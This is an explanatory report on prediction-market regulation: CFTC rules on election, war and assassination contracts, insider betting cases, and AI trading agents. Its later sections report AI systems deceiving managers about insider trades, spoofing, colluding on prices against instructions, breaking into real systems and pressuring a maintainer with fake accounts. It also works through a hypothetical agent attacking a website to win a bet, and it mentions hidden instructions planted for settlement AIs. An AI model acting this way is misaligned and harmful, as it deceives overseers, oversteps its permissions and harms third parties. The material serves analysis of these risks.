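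The agency has since adopted Cobb's view. It now considers the reasoning behind its Nadex and Kalshi orders incorrect, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026). In June 2026 it proposed a definition of gaming that excludes elections, and on 4 December it approved a final rule on the special rule's categories, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

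### Election betting in Britain

Britain also allows betting on elections, but it got there without disputes over hedging or the meaning of gaming. Bookmakers have taken political bets openly since the 1960s, and British law treats these bets as ordinary gambling. A bookmaker needs a licence from the Gambling Commission but doesn't have to show that anyone will use a bet on the next prime minister to manage a business risk. Traders can also bet against each other on Betfair, an exchange. The law relies mainly on licensing and on a criminal offence of cheating at gambling, in section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005.

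A scandal in 2024 tested this approach. On 22 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July, earlier than most people expected. Three days before the announcement, Craig Williams, a Conservative member of Parliament and Sunak's parliamentary aide, had bet £100 on a July election at odds of 5 to 1, and he stood to win £500. The Gambling Commission began an investigation, and it emerged that other people connected to the party and some police officers had also bet on the date. The Conservatives withdrew their support from Williams and another candidate during the campaign. In April 2025 the commission charged fifteen people, including Williams, with cheating.

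The suspected misconduct was the use of inside information. One man chose the election date and a small circle could learn it early, so nobody needed to influence a vote. Control of Congress, by contrast, depends on millions of voters, and no insider can know it in advance. The scandal therefore does little to support the CFTC's fear that betting would corrupt elections, but it is good evidence that political staff will use what they know, even for £500.

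It also exposed a gap in the British rules. The Gambling Act gives deception and interference as examples of cheating but doesn't mention inside information, so prosecutors have to rely on a general offence for these bets. Kalshi's list of barred traders was clearer and applied in advance, though it left out campaign volunteers, consultants and donors. British bookmakers had the advantage of knowing their customers and keeping stakes on such questions small. Press reports at the time said the bookmaker's own checks had flagged Williams's bet.

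### Why the ban depended on one word

Cobb never reached the question of whether election betting was harmful, and Millett found the evidence of harm insufficient for a temporary order, so neither American court decided that it was harmless. Judges and legislators had raised the same objections as the CFTC since the early nineteenth century, and many states still had laws against election betting when Kalshi won. Those laws named elections explicitly, but the special rule did not, so the CFTC had to argue that election betting was "gaming", a word the rule's author had illustrated with the Super Bowl.

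The state bans mattered less than they would have a century earlier, because Kalshi sold its contracts on a federally licensed exchange. The CFTC maintains that federal law displaces state gambling law on such exchanges, and by June 2026 it had sued gambling authorities in eight states over this. If the agency is right, election betting can go ahead without states repealing their old laws. The special rule was then the main remaining obstacle, and after the 2000 repeal the agency could use it only by first showing that a contract belonged on the list.

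The CFTC's better option was the last item on the list, which let it declare election betting similar to the other activities through a formal rule with public comment. Millett pointed out that it had never used this power, although seven years had passed since the Kid Rock poll. With such a rule, the agency would still have had to explain convincingly why elections resemble gaming or war, but it would have been arguing about harm instead of dictionary definitions. Its 2024 proposal came too late and relied mainly on a broad definition of gaming.

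The change of administration probably mattered as much as the legal argument. Different commissioners might have continued an appeal on a question that the judges considered close. No industry with money at stake pressed Congress to intervene, whereas film studios had done so over box-office receipts. Several senators wrote to the CFTC opposing Kalshi's contracts, but as of June 2026 the legal definition of a commodity still excluded only onions and box-office receipts.

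## Bets on war and the deaths of leaders, 2025–2026

Once Kalshi could sell election contracts, the dispute moved to events that the special rule of 2010 lists, including war and assassination. By then event contracts had become a mass-market product. Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that customers traded about $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025, from 1.55 million accounts. That is roughly $3,900 an account, although trading volume counts the same money again each time a customer uses it.

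Betting on war was a smaller business, but in early 2026 Polymarket customers traded about half a billion dollars of contracts on when the United States would strike Iran. They traded on Polymarket's offshore exchange, which was not registered with the CFTC.

### The Maduro trades

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. Polymarket offered contracts on whether he would be out of office by the end of the month. In the days before the raid, when few people expected him to fall so soon, one anonymous account bet a little over $30,000 that he would. It made more than $400,000 at the expense of the traders on the other side. Its contracts paid out $1 each, so it must have bought them for 7 or 8 cents on average.

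On 23 April the CFTC charged a US service member with insider trading in contracts related to Maduro. It alleges that the service member used confidential information about a US military operation to trade on an unregistered platform. When the agency cited the case in a footnote to a proposed rule in June, it still described the conduct as alleged.

The CFTC's Rule 180.1 already prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty of trust. The agency did not need the special rule for such cases, because that rule only governs which contracts an exchange may list. Its enforcement staff had issued an advisory in February on illegal trading in prediction markets. According to Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026), the advisory followed two insider trading cases that an exchange had handled itself.

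The accusation resembles the one against the Conservative politicians who bet on the date of the 2024 British election, since in both cases a few people knew a date that the public did not. The bets on the raid risked more than embarrassing a government, because a leaked raid can get soldiers killed. Bettors can leak a raid without telling anyone, since heavy buying raises a public price, which Maduro's guards could have watched. The raid succeeded, so any warning they got from the price did not stop it.

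### Kalshi's contract on Iran's Supreme Leader

Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, offered a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's Supreme Leader. Trading in it exceeded $50 million. Khamenei was 86 and held the post for life, so anyone who bought the contract was largely betting on his death.

Under the terms of Kalshi's contract on Khamenei leaving office, if he left solely because he died, the contract would pay its last traded price before his death instead of $1. US and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, and Kalshi applied the clause. It refunded trading fees, but some customers who had expected the full $1 sued.

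The clause removes most of the reward for a killing. If the price is 40 cents just before the death, the contract pays 40 cents instead of $1. The clause does less to limit trading on inside information. Someone who knew that strikes were coming could have bought at 20 cents and doubled their money when the first reports pushed the price to 40.

### When a contract counts as a bet on war

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a general test for whether a contract involves war, assassination or another listed activity (Federal Register, 2026). A contract does so only if something that happens within that activity determines how the contract settles. For example, a contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but a contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, because it settles on a measurement of shipping, even though a war would change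 the amount.

The agency read the listed activities broadly. It counts a single missile strike on Kyiv as war, even if undeclared, and a politically motivated cyberattack that shuts down a power grid as terrorism. It counts any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States as assassination, because it treats anyone who is the subject of an event contract as prominent. It classifies killings inside the country as unlawful activity.

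This test still lets businesses hedge. A refinery that depends on Gulf oil would lose money if tankers stopped sailing, so a contract on oil shipments tracks its losses more closely than a contract on whether a war starts. But someone planning to attack tankers could still profit by buying contracts on low oil shipments, or simply buying oil, much as they could from a contract on war. Looney had made a similar point about share prices in the dispute over the Pentagon's market.

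Contracts like Kalshi's are harder to classify because their terms may not mention violence. The CFTC proposed that a contract should count as involving assassination, terrorism or war if one of these could settle it, unless the terms rule that out. In the CFTC's example, a contract on whether Maduro is out of office by a certain date would count as involving assassination unless it settled only on electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death.

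Under the redrafted contract, being killed does not count as leaving office, so if someone kills the leader, the contract oddly settles as "no" and everyone who bet against his departure collects $1 per contract. The table shows how much each side gains or loses per contract from a killing when "yes" trades at 40 cents and "no" at 60 cents.

| Terms of the contract | Holder of "yes" | Holder of "no" |
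|---|---|---|
| Any departure counts, including a killing | gains 60 cents | loses 60 cents |
| A death pays the last price before it (Kalshi) | no change | no change |
| A killing does not count as a departure (the CFTC's redraft) | loses 40 cents | gains 40 cents |

The redraft therefore shifts the reward for a killing to traders on the other side of the market. Kalshi's clause is better at removing the incentive, but it is less clear that it would pass the CFTC's test, because a killing would still end the contract and determine what it pays. An exchange could combine the two by listing the permitted ways of leaving office and settling at the last price if the leader left any other way.

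### Why the CFTC objected to these contracts

The CFTC wrote in June that contracts on terrorism, assassination and war were "highly likely" to be against the public interest. Its best-supported reason was the risk to classified information. People with security clearances could trade on what they know, and the agency worried that foreign intelligence services would target them for information worth trading on. It cited the charge against the service member as an example.

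It also feared that people planning an attack on a particular place could buy "no" to lower the apparent chance of an attack and draw guards away. The Pentagon's research agency had raised the same possibility when it cancelled its market in 2003.

Hiding a planned attack by pushing down its market price costs money, unlike insider trading. Suppose an attack contract trades at 20 cents and the planners buy 100,000 "no" contracts, which pushes it down to 5 cents. They pay an average of about 87.5 cents per contract and lose the whole $87,500 when they carry out the attack. A small group might not be able to afford that, though a government easily could. The deception also fails if the people guarding the target ignore the price. The CFTC thought this danger could grow as trading increased, but it did not discuss that moving the price also costs more in a busier market.

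The CFTC also argued that these prices carry very little information, because governments hide the relevant facts and the people who know them may not lawfully trade. This is compatible with its fear that prices could give away a raid, because a price can be uninformative for months and then reveal a great deal on the day an insider starts buying. That combination is bad for ordinary traders, who can only guess and then lose money to the insider.

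The CFTC wrote that private experts with relevant information should report it to the authorities rather than trade on it. Its example was a terrorism expert who comes across messages about a plot to kill a public figure. Senator Ron Wyden had said much the same in 2003, when Robin Hanson was defending markets as a way to learn from people who would never contact the authorities, a group the CFTC did not consider.

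War also makes contracts hard to settle. The agency referred to the "fog of war", in which nobody can reliably tell what has happened. But definitions can cause as much trouble as facts. It was clear within hours that American troops had entered Venezuela and taken Maduro. Polymarket decided that the raid was not an invasion, so customers who had bet on an invasion by the end of January lost.

Finally, the CFTC argued that a payout could encourage someone to commit violence, and that it was wrong "to profit from the potential assassination of a human being". It cited no case of anyone killing or attacking someone to profit from an event contract. The first argument is about moral hazard, so its strength depends on how likely such violence is, while the second rests on repugnance and would apply even if nobody ever acted on the incentive.

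The agency paid less attention to people who could lawfully cause the event. In discussing sport, it warned that a single player or coach can decide the outcome of a contract on the next pitch or play, and said it would probably bar such contracts. An official who advises on whether to launch a strike this week or next is in a similar position. In the inequality from the start of this history, that official may be able to change the probability a great deal, and the cost of leaning one way in a meeting is close to zero. The main deterrent is the risk of punishment for trading on secret information, which works only if investigators can identify the trader.

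### The argument about offshore trading

The CFTC also argued that if demand for a contract is strong, banning it in the United States would probably send traders to foreign exchanges that American regulators can't supervise. It would therefore count the likelihood of traders moving abroad against a ban.

The Maduro trades support the first part of this argument, since they took place on an unregistered platform and no decision about what registered exchanges may list would have prevented them. They are weaker evidence that listing the same contract at home would help. A registered exchange can check its customers and report suspicious trades, and Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that exchanges will have to collect trader identity data from January 2027. But a soldier with secret information would still have a reason to use a platform with fewer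 checks. The CFTC still brought its case, which suggests that it can pursue Americans who trade offshore.

The argument would also count against banning any popular contract, because people will pay to bet on almost anything and a ban sends some of them elsewhere. The CFTC treated it as one consideration among several, and evidently thought the others much stronger for war and assassination.

### The rule of 4 December 2026

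The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026 (release 9334-26). Its chairman, Michael Selig, called the rule a "durable, transparent framework". The rule takes effect 60 days after the Federal Register publishes it. Under it, a contract still involves a listed activity only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity.

That finding does not ban the contract, because the agency must then weigh several factors together to decide whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), these include whether people can use the contract to hedge or discover prices, how easily it can be manipulated, whether it can be settled reliably, whether it encourages the misuse of confidential information, and whether the exchange is equipped to police it. The CFTC expects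 to find against the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley of Oregon, wrote to the agency in April asking it to use its existing powers to prohibit contracts on war, military action, terrorism, elections and sport. The trading firm Susquehanna and an industry group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets, wanted the automatic prohibition in the 2011 regulation removed. The industry got the form of rule it wanted, but the senators will get most of what they wanted on war and assassination if the commissioners act as they say they expect to.

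The CFTC must open any review within 10 days of an exchange listing the contract. Counting from the start of the review, it has until day 15 to send the exchange its concerns in writing, and the exchange has until day 30 to reply or offer changes. Staff may make a recommendation by day 60, the exchange can answer it by day 70, and the commissioners can issue an order by day 90. If they don't issue one, the contract may stay on the market.

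Contracts on military strikes often last only a few weeks. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* pointed out that under the June proposal a contract could trade before the agency decided it was contrary to the public interest. A contract on whether one country will bomb another this month could open, trade and pay out before the staff had to make a recommendation, unless the agency moved faster than its timetable requires. As a partial remedy, the proposal would let the commissioners issue one order for a group of similar contracts. After a first order against contracts on strikes, an exchange would have little reason to list another.

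When the CFTC proposed the default, Shaw (2026) argued in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that it turned a failure to review a contract into approval, and that the default's purpose was to make it difficult for a future commission to change course. The CFTC said that exchanges need certainty and that it should not have to issue an order approving every contract it decides to leave alone.

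Shaw's criticism is persuasive for contracts on war. Under the June proposal, commissioners had to weigh the factors in writing and explain any departure from earlier decisions if they blocked a contract, but they needed no reasons to allow one. They could therefore permit a contract on an invasion by doing nothing. The expectation that such contracts will nearly always fail reflects how the present commissioners intend to use their discretion, and their successors could use it differently.

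### Congress and the states

Members of Congress proposed firmer rules. After Maduro's capture, Representative Ritchie Torres of New York introduced a bill to stop federal officials and employees from trading on government matters about which they have inside information. Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban registered exchanges from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths, without any weighing of factors. Senator Murphy's BETS OFF Act would also cover government actions in general. When the CFTC finished its own rule, Congress had not changed the list it wrote into the special rule in 2010.

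The states' lawsuits and cease-and-desist orders mainly concern contracts on sports rather than war or death. Sports contracts compete with the bookmakers that states license and tax, and the legal dispute is over whether federal law overrides state gambling law. Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* describes a large number of such lawsuits across the country. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the June proposal also has implications for the authority of Native American tribes, many of which run casinos. One tribe, the Pechanga Band, had urged the CFTC to keep the 2011 prohibition.

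State gambling laws don't distinguish bets on war from other bets. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value "upon a future contingent event not under one's control", which describes nearly every event contract. If the states win, they could remove contracts on wars along with those on football and hurricanes. If they lose, the CFTC's rule will be the main limit on which wars and killings Americans can bet on at a registered exchange.

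### Old arguments in the new rule

The CFTC has dropped its old arguments for treating election contracts as gaming or unlawful activity. It now defines gaming as a recreational or entertaining activity with rules, whose measurable results depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. In June it said that elections fall outside this definition because they choose leaders and depend on voters' judgement. It added that crediting a politician's victory to luck or to skill at convincing voters would be "cynical, at best". That argument is weak, since campaigns spend heavily on people with that skill. The better reason is that elections are not held for recreation or entertainment.

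The CFTC said that contracts on election results would generally fall outside the special rule, so the old fears about bribed voters and false polls are no longer grounds for applying it. Exchanges must still show that election contracts are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The agency did not explain how this position fits with its treatment of Maduro. A killing can settle a contract on whether a candidate will win, just as it can settle one on whether a president will leave office.

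It also declined to bring back the economic purpose test. Hedging now counts in a contract's favour, but a contract can survive without it.

In a passage about sport, the CFTC adopted a version of Sandel's argument about corruption. It said it would probably bar contracts on fights between players, because they could give people a reason to provoke one. It reasoned that such a market would harm "the culture of athletic competition" even if hardly anyone acted on that incentive. It also said it would probably bar contracts on a particular athlete's injury, partly because they could reward people for causing physical harm. Critics once made the same complaints about insurance policies on strangers' lives.

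The special rule doesn't cover a contract on whether a named person will die of natural causes within the year, the oldest of these bets, because it involves no crime, war, assassination or game. When the CFTC redrafted the Maduro contract, it listed natural death among the acceptable ways for the contract to pay. On that reasoning, the rule would not cover a contract like the policy on Alderman Bond that underwriters sold at Lloyd's in 1768, if its terms excluded murder, unless the agency added such contracts to the rule's list by a new regulation. Schiff's bill would ban such a contract.

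## What AI agents do as traders, and how they can affect outcomes

The CFTC's new rule governs which contracts an exchange may list but doesn't address what kind of trader buys them. Software already places most of the trades on Polymarket. Much of it follows fixed instructions, such as buying whenever a price falls well below its recent average. An AI agent instead uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read a contract's question and estimate what the contract is worth.

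### From a question to an order

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade with on Kalshi. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a program fetched the latest prices and sent each model a summary of its cash, holdings and recent gains and losses. The model could search the web and save notes for later rounds. It then chose whether to buy or sell, and the program checked that the account had enough money for the order before sending it to the exchange.

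Exchanges accept such orders through an API, which lets a program do what a customer does on the website. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, built a test version with commands to look up prices, check holdings, and place or cancel orders. Their instructions to the model emphasize fees. On a 50-cent contract, an order that trades at once costs 1.75 cents in fees, about four times as much as one that waits for somebody to accept it.

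Estimating the probability is the hard part. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that most makers of successful forecasting programs, or bots, combine several forecasts for each question. More than a third keep the result from getting too close to 0 or 100 per cent, because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. Prize-winning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, and the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question.

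Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, give formulas for turning the estimate into a bet. Let p be the estimated probability, m the price and T the number of days until the contract settles. Their agent ranks contracts by the expected return on each dollar per month:

(p/m − 1) × 30/T.

Suppose the agent puts the chance at 60 per cent, the contract costs 50 cents and it settles in 15 days. The expected return is 20 per cent in half a month, for a score of 0.4. A contract at the same price with an estimated chance of 70 per cent looks better, but if it settles in six months its score is only about 0.07, so the agent prefers the first one. It then stakes

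¼ × (p − m)/(1 − m)

of its money. The fraction after the ¼ is the Kelly criterion, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the estimate is right. Wang and colleagues use a quarter of it because the estimate may be wrong. In the example, an agent with $10,000 stakes $500 and gets 1,000 contracts. Ordinary code outside the language model then rejects the order if it breaks a limit on the size of a bet or on total exposure.

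### How much of the trading is automated

In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk reported, in *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, that more than 30 per cent of Polymarket wallets, the accounts that hold customers' money, were using AI agents. The article attributes the figure to the analytics platform LayerHub, but doesn't explain what LayerHub counted as an agent, how it identified them, or what period the figure covers. Most of the article is an interview with David Minarsch, whose company, Valory, makes an agent that trades on Polymarket.

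Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, so outsiders can count them. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.35 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery counted a wallet as machine-run if, in any month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. The 12,685 wallets that met this test were 0.5 per cent of the total, but they placed 63 per cent of all trades and accounted for 28 per cent of the money traded.

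The test misses slow software, including an agent that checks prices every half hour. But only about 3 per cent of wallets typically waited less than 30 seconds between trades, and machines may not run all of them. CoinDesk's figure could still be right under a looser definition, but the article gives no definition, so the figure is not good evidence of how many wallets use AI.

Bitquery's own count has a different limit, because it detects automation but can't distinguish a language model from a simple script. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of ten cryptocurrency investment projects, ran into the same problem. Blockchain records show what an account did, but not who or what decided to do it. Most of the advertised "agents" in the study did not trade on their own, and one suggests trades that its user has to approve. So nobody can give a reliable figure for the share of trading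 that AI models do.

The records do show where automation matters most. Bitquery sorted trades by how long the contract still had to run.

| Time left before settlement | Machine-run wallets' share of the money |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 55.3% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 31.1% |
| An hour to a day | 26.1% |
| A day to a week | 19.3% |
| More than a week | 16.2% |

*Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) used a different test and found a similar pattern in cryptocurrency contracts. Automated accounts made up 55 to 62 per cent of volume in contracts lasting 5 or 15 minutes, but 31 per cent in those lasting from four hours to a week. People rarely trade at the pace of the shortest contracts. The median Polymarket user made 46 trades over 10 active days, according to Pew Research Center (2026), while one account in Bitquery's data, swisstony, made nearly six million in 11 months.

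### AI against human forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question in each comparison, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
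| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between professionals and bots is far too small to show that the professionals are still better. The best professionals have more of an edge individually, and took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone separately. The bots vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

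Other comparisons give similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot was leading Metaculus's summer tournament on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places, though he works with an AI forecasting company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable in July 2026 from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from those.

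Matching the best humans is not enough to make money. A trader who estimates 60 per cent when the price is 60 cents may be accurate, but can expect no profit and still pays fees. *The copier line*, a forum post about the institute's benchmark, found that of 527 forecasters who had seen the market's price before answering, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to doubt AI forecasts. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better.

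### Whether trading agents make money

All six models in Prediction Arena lost money on Kalshi over 57 days in early 2026, with losses ranging from 16.0 to 30.8 per cent. The models that did the most research did no better. On Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole exchange, they lost only 1.1 per cent on average. But they traded much less there, and one made no trades, so they may have lost less only because they risked less. These models are well behind the best available in December 2026.

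Wang and colleagues found in that test that the models often ignored advice about risk in their instructions. Limits set in the code, such as a cap of 15 per cent of the account on any one market, did hold.

Back-tests, which run a strategy on past data, are cheaper than live trading but easier to get wrong. A model's training data may include the outcome, and the model can't reliably ignore it. Arora and Malpani reduced this risk by replaying four Kalshi events from January 2026 with a small, older model. The model lost 2.77 per cent of its starting money. A program that traded at random lost less, 0.13 per cent, mainly because it traded far less. A simple rule that bought after falls and sold after rises gained 1.67 per cent, but nearly all of that gain came from a single Bitcoin event, so it is weak evidence that the rule would work again.

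Wang and colleagues compared trading strategies by replaying their agent's past decisions, so that every strategy used the same forecasts and prices. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7 per cent. Their full system chose 42 trades and gained 15.9 per cent, or $131 on $820 of bets. However, the forecasts had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. Betting $10 on each of the same 42 trades lost 4.7 per cent, so the system's profit came from the sizes of its bets. That could be due to skill or to a few lucky large bets, and Wang and colleagues call their results preliminary. In live trading, the agent had made $53.92 over 20 predictions.

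People who sell trading agents make much rosier claims. Minarsch told CoinDesk that over 37 per cent of his company's Polystrat agents had made a profit, more than twice the share among human traders. He also reported returns of up to 376 per cent on a single trade. A winning 21-cent contract returns 376 per cent, so that figure describes one good bet. The 37 per cent is also unremarkable next to Bitquery's results for contracts that opened and settled over nine days in August, in which 34.4 per cent of machine-run wallets and 37.8 per cent of the others made a profit. The machine-run wallets lost $2.8 million in total, mostly in fees.

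Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) repeats a more spectacular claim, that $35 became $2 million on Kalshi. This is roughly like winning 16 even-money bets in a row, staking the whole sum each time. If 65,000 people tried it, one would probably succeed by luck, and we would hear about that person rather than the others.

### Markets made up of AI traders

If agents come to dominate some markets, the prices will depend on how well they learn from each other's trades. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this by giving three AI traders different clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. The traders took turns trading against an automated market maker, and could learn what the others knew only from the price and, in some versions, public messages.

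Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight language models. In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the typical market ended with the right answer priced at almost $1. In a harder kind, it ended at 73 cents. The hardest kind resembled a puzzle in which players see every face but their own and must work out from the others' behaviour whether their own is dirty. There the typical price was 50 cents, which gives no information about the answer. People in related experiments also struggle when they have to reason more than about two steps into what others know.

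Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models. They did better than the weaker models on the three easier puzzles and failed about as often on the hardest. On that puzzle, though, their prices stayed near 50 cents, while the weaker models had often been confidently wrong. This is a useful improvement because a price near 50 cents at least doesn't mislead anyone.

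The traders also withheld information. In 99 per cent of markets, their public messages were on average shorter than their private notes and differed in content. They became more open in rounds three, six and nine, as if the game were about to end, even when several rounds remained. Galanis takes this as a sign that they were copying a pattern rather than following a plan. Letting them talk did not make prices better or worse.

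*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* simulates a different danger, one rich trader with a mistaken or biased view. The simulated bettors follow simple mathematical rules and don't use AI models. The rich trader moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's money and the size of its error. The other bettors corrected the price, but took longer if they were slow to change their minds or tended to follow the market. A bettor who keeps 30 per cent of an old belief at each step has 9 per cent of an initial error left after two steps, while one who keeps 90 per cent still has about 35 per cent left after ten.

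AI agents that rely on the market price, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done, would behave like the followers in the simulation. Thousands of agents built on the same model could also make the same mistake at the same time and move the price as one large trader would. For this reason, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Market Is the Reward* that agreement among copies of one agent should count as a single source.

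### Deceptive orders and inside information

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders see demand that isn't there. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) uses it as a case study of misconduct that arises in automated trading without anybody designing it. In an earlier paper, *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd wrote a simulated trader that spoofed and used it to train a detector. He then replaced that trader with one that learned to maximise its profit, and it began spoofing by itself. When Byrd lowered its reward each time the detector found spoofing, the trader stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. This fix depended on already having examples of spoofing to train the detector on.

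*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on inside information. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio and under pressure to improve its results. The model received a private tip about a profitable trade, along with messages that made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip anyway and consistently hid the real reason when it reported to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

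GPT-4 is long out of date, and one invented scenario can't show how often agents would do this in practice. But later experiments have also found misconduct by newer models in market settings. Chen and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which language models that reason step by step kept prices high together in pricing games, even when they were instructed not to. Galanis told his AI traders how earlier markets had gone, hoping to improve their prices, but this made their messages more deceptive instead.

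### Can an agent cause the event it has bet on?

The agents in Prediction Arena could only trade, search the web and write notes, so they had almost no way to influence an event. An agent with an email account, a payment card and the ability to run code would have many more ways to do so. Some popular contracts depend on online activity. Zhang and colleagues' list of Kalshi markets included music and video streaming rankings, and Armani mentions Polymarket contracts on Elon Musk's posts. An agent could try to move a streaming chart with fake listeners, or provoke a post by replying to earlier ones.

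AI agents also weaken the protection that small markets give against sabotage. In the earlier thin-market example, a saboteur could expect only $800 before costs for days of risky work. An agent might make the attempt for a few dollars of computing time and repeat it in a hundred markets. Minarsch says agents are well suited to the many small questions that people don't bother to research. Those are also the questions that the fewest people watch. In the inequality q × d > c, the agent doesn't need a large q if c is close to zero.

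To manipulate the settlement of a cryptocurrency contract that lasts a few minutes, a trader needs no tools beyond the ability to trade the currency. Bitquery's figures show that machines are most active in these short contracts, but not that they are manipulating settlements.

An agent could also interfere with how the exchange decides who won, without influencing the event itself. Chen and colleagues warn that traders may publish misleading evidence, or hide instructions in documents that an AI system reads when it settles a contract. They want exchanges to test such systems with false and conflicting sources. They also argue that exchanges should not list contracts that reward people for causing the event they bet on.

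Incidents in 2026 showed that agents sometimes act on the real world in ways nobody intended. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into a real company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. In another July test, by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, though newer models attacked less.

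No bet motivated any of these incidents. The testers switched off some safeguards in the institute's test, so the test doesn't show how often a commercial product would behave this way. But the agents pursued a goal in ways their testers had not foreseen, and an instruction to make money on event contracts also gives an agent a goal. The models in Prediction Arena had been told to maximise profit. If one of them had held a contract on a software project's release date, it could have tried to win by putting pressure on the maintainer.

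It would be hard to tell whether an agent has already done something like this for a bet. A blockchain shows which wallet collected the money, but not what software controlled it, and the interference could happen on a website unconnected to the exchange. The best evidence would be a log of the agent's reasoning and actions. Zhang and colleagues kept complete logs for their models, but outsiders usually see only the trades.

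## What the earlier rules would do to AI agents that trade

The older rules on bets depend on the bettor being able to own money, sign a form and fear prison. In law an AI agent can do none of these things, so each rule has to work through the agent's operator, the person or firm it acts for. That is enough only if what happens to the operator changes what the agent does.

### A bet that a website will fail

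Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a small company's website goes down for an hour this week. The site has a 10 per cent chance of failing on its own, and the contract costs 10 cents. An agent whose only instruction is to maximise the profit in its trading account has spent $200 on 2,000 contracts. It can also run code and pay for online services. For $20 it could flood the site with fake visitors and raise the chance of a failure to 90 per cent. In the inequality q × d > c, d is 0.8, and the attack raises the account's expected payout by $1,600.

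A human holder would also count the risk of punishment. If the chance of conviction is 5 per cent and the holder would pay $200,000 to avoid the penalty, c rises by $10,000 and the attack loses money on average. The agent's instruction covers only the account, so the agent doesn't count the operator's legal risk. An operator may also face less risk than a human attacker, because prosecutors would have to prove what the operator intended. The middle row of the table assumes that prosecutors prove this one time in ten.

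| Whose costs count | c | The attack pays above |
|---|---|---|
| A person who attacks the site and risks conviction | $10,020 | 12,525 contracts |
| An operator with a tenth of that risk | $1,020 | 1,275 contracts |
| An agent scored only on its account | $20 | 25 contracts |

Many AI models would refuse to attack the site. But the incidents of 2026 showed that agents sometimes break into real systems to reach a goal, and one such agent is enough for the example. With the full risk in the first row, the attack costs the operator $8,420 on average, which is a good reason to restrain the agent. With a tenth of that risk, the operator gains $580 on average and no longer has that reason.

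### A stake in the event, and a payout no larger than the loss

A rule of insurable interest would bar the purchase unless the operator stood to lose money from the outage, as a shop that sells through the site would. It would also bar everyone who trades on opinion alone, leaving few people to sell the shop its hedge. *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026), by the consultancy Brattle, gives a reason to accept that drawback. It argues that many event contract positions are speculative, and that speculative positions increase the incentive to influence the event.

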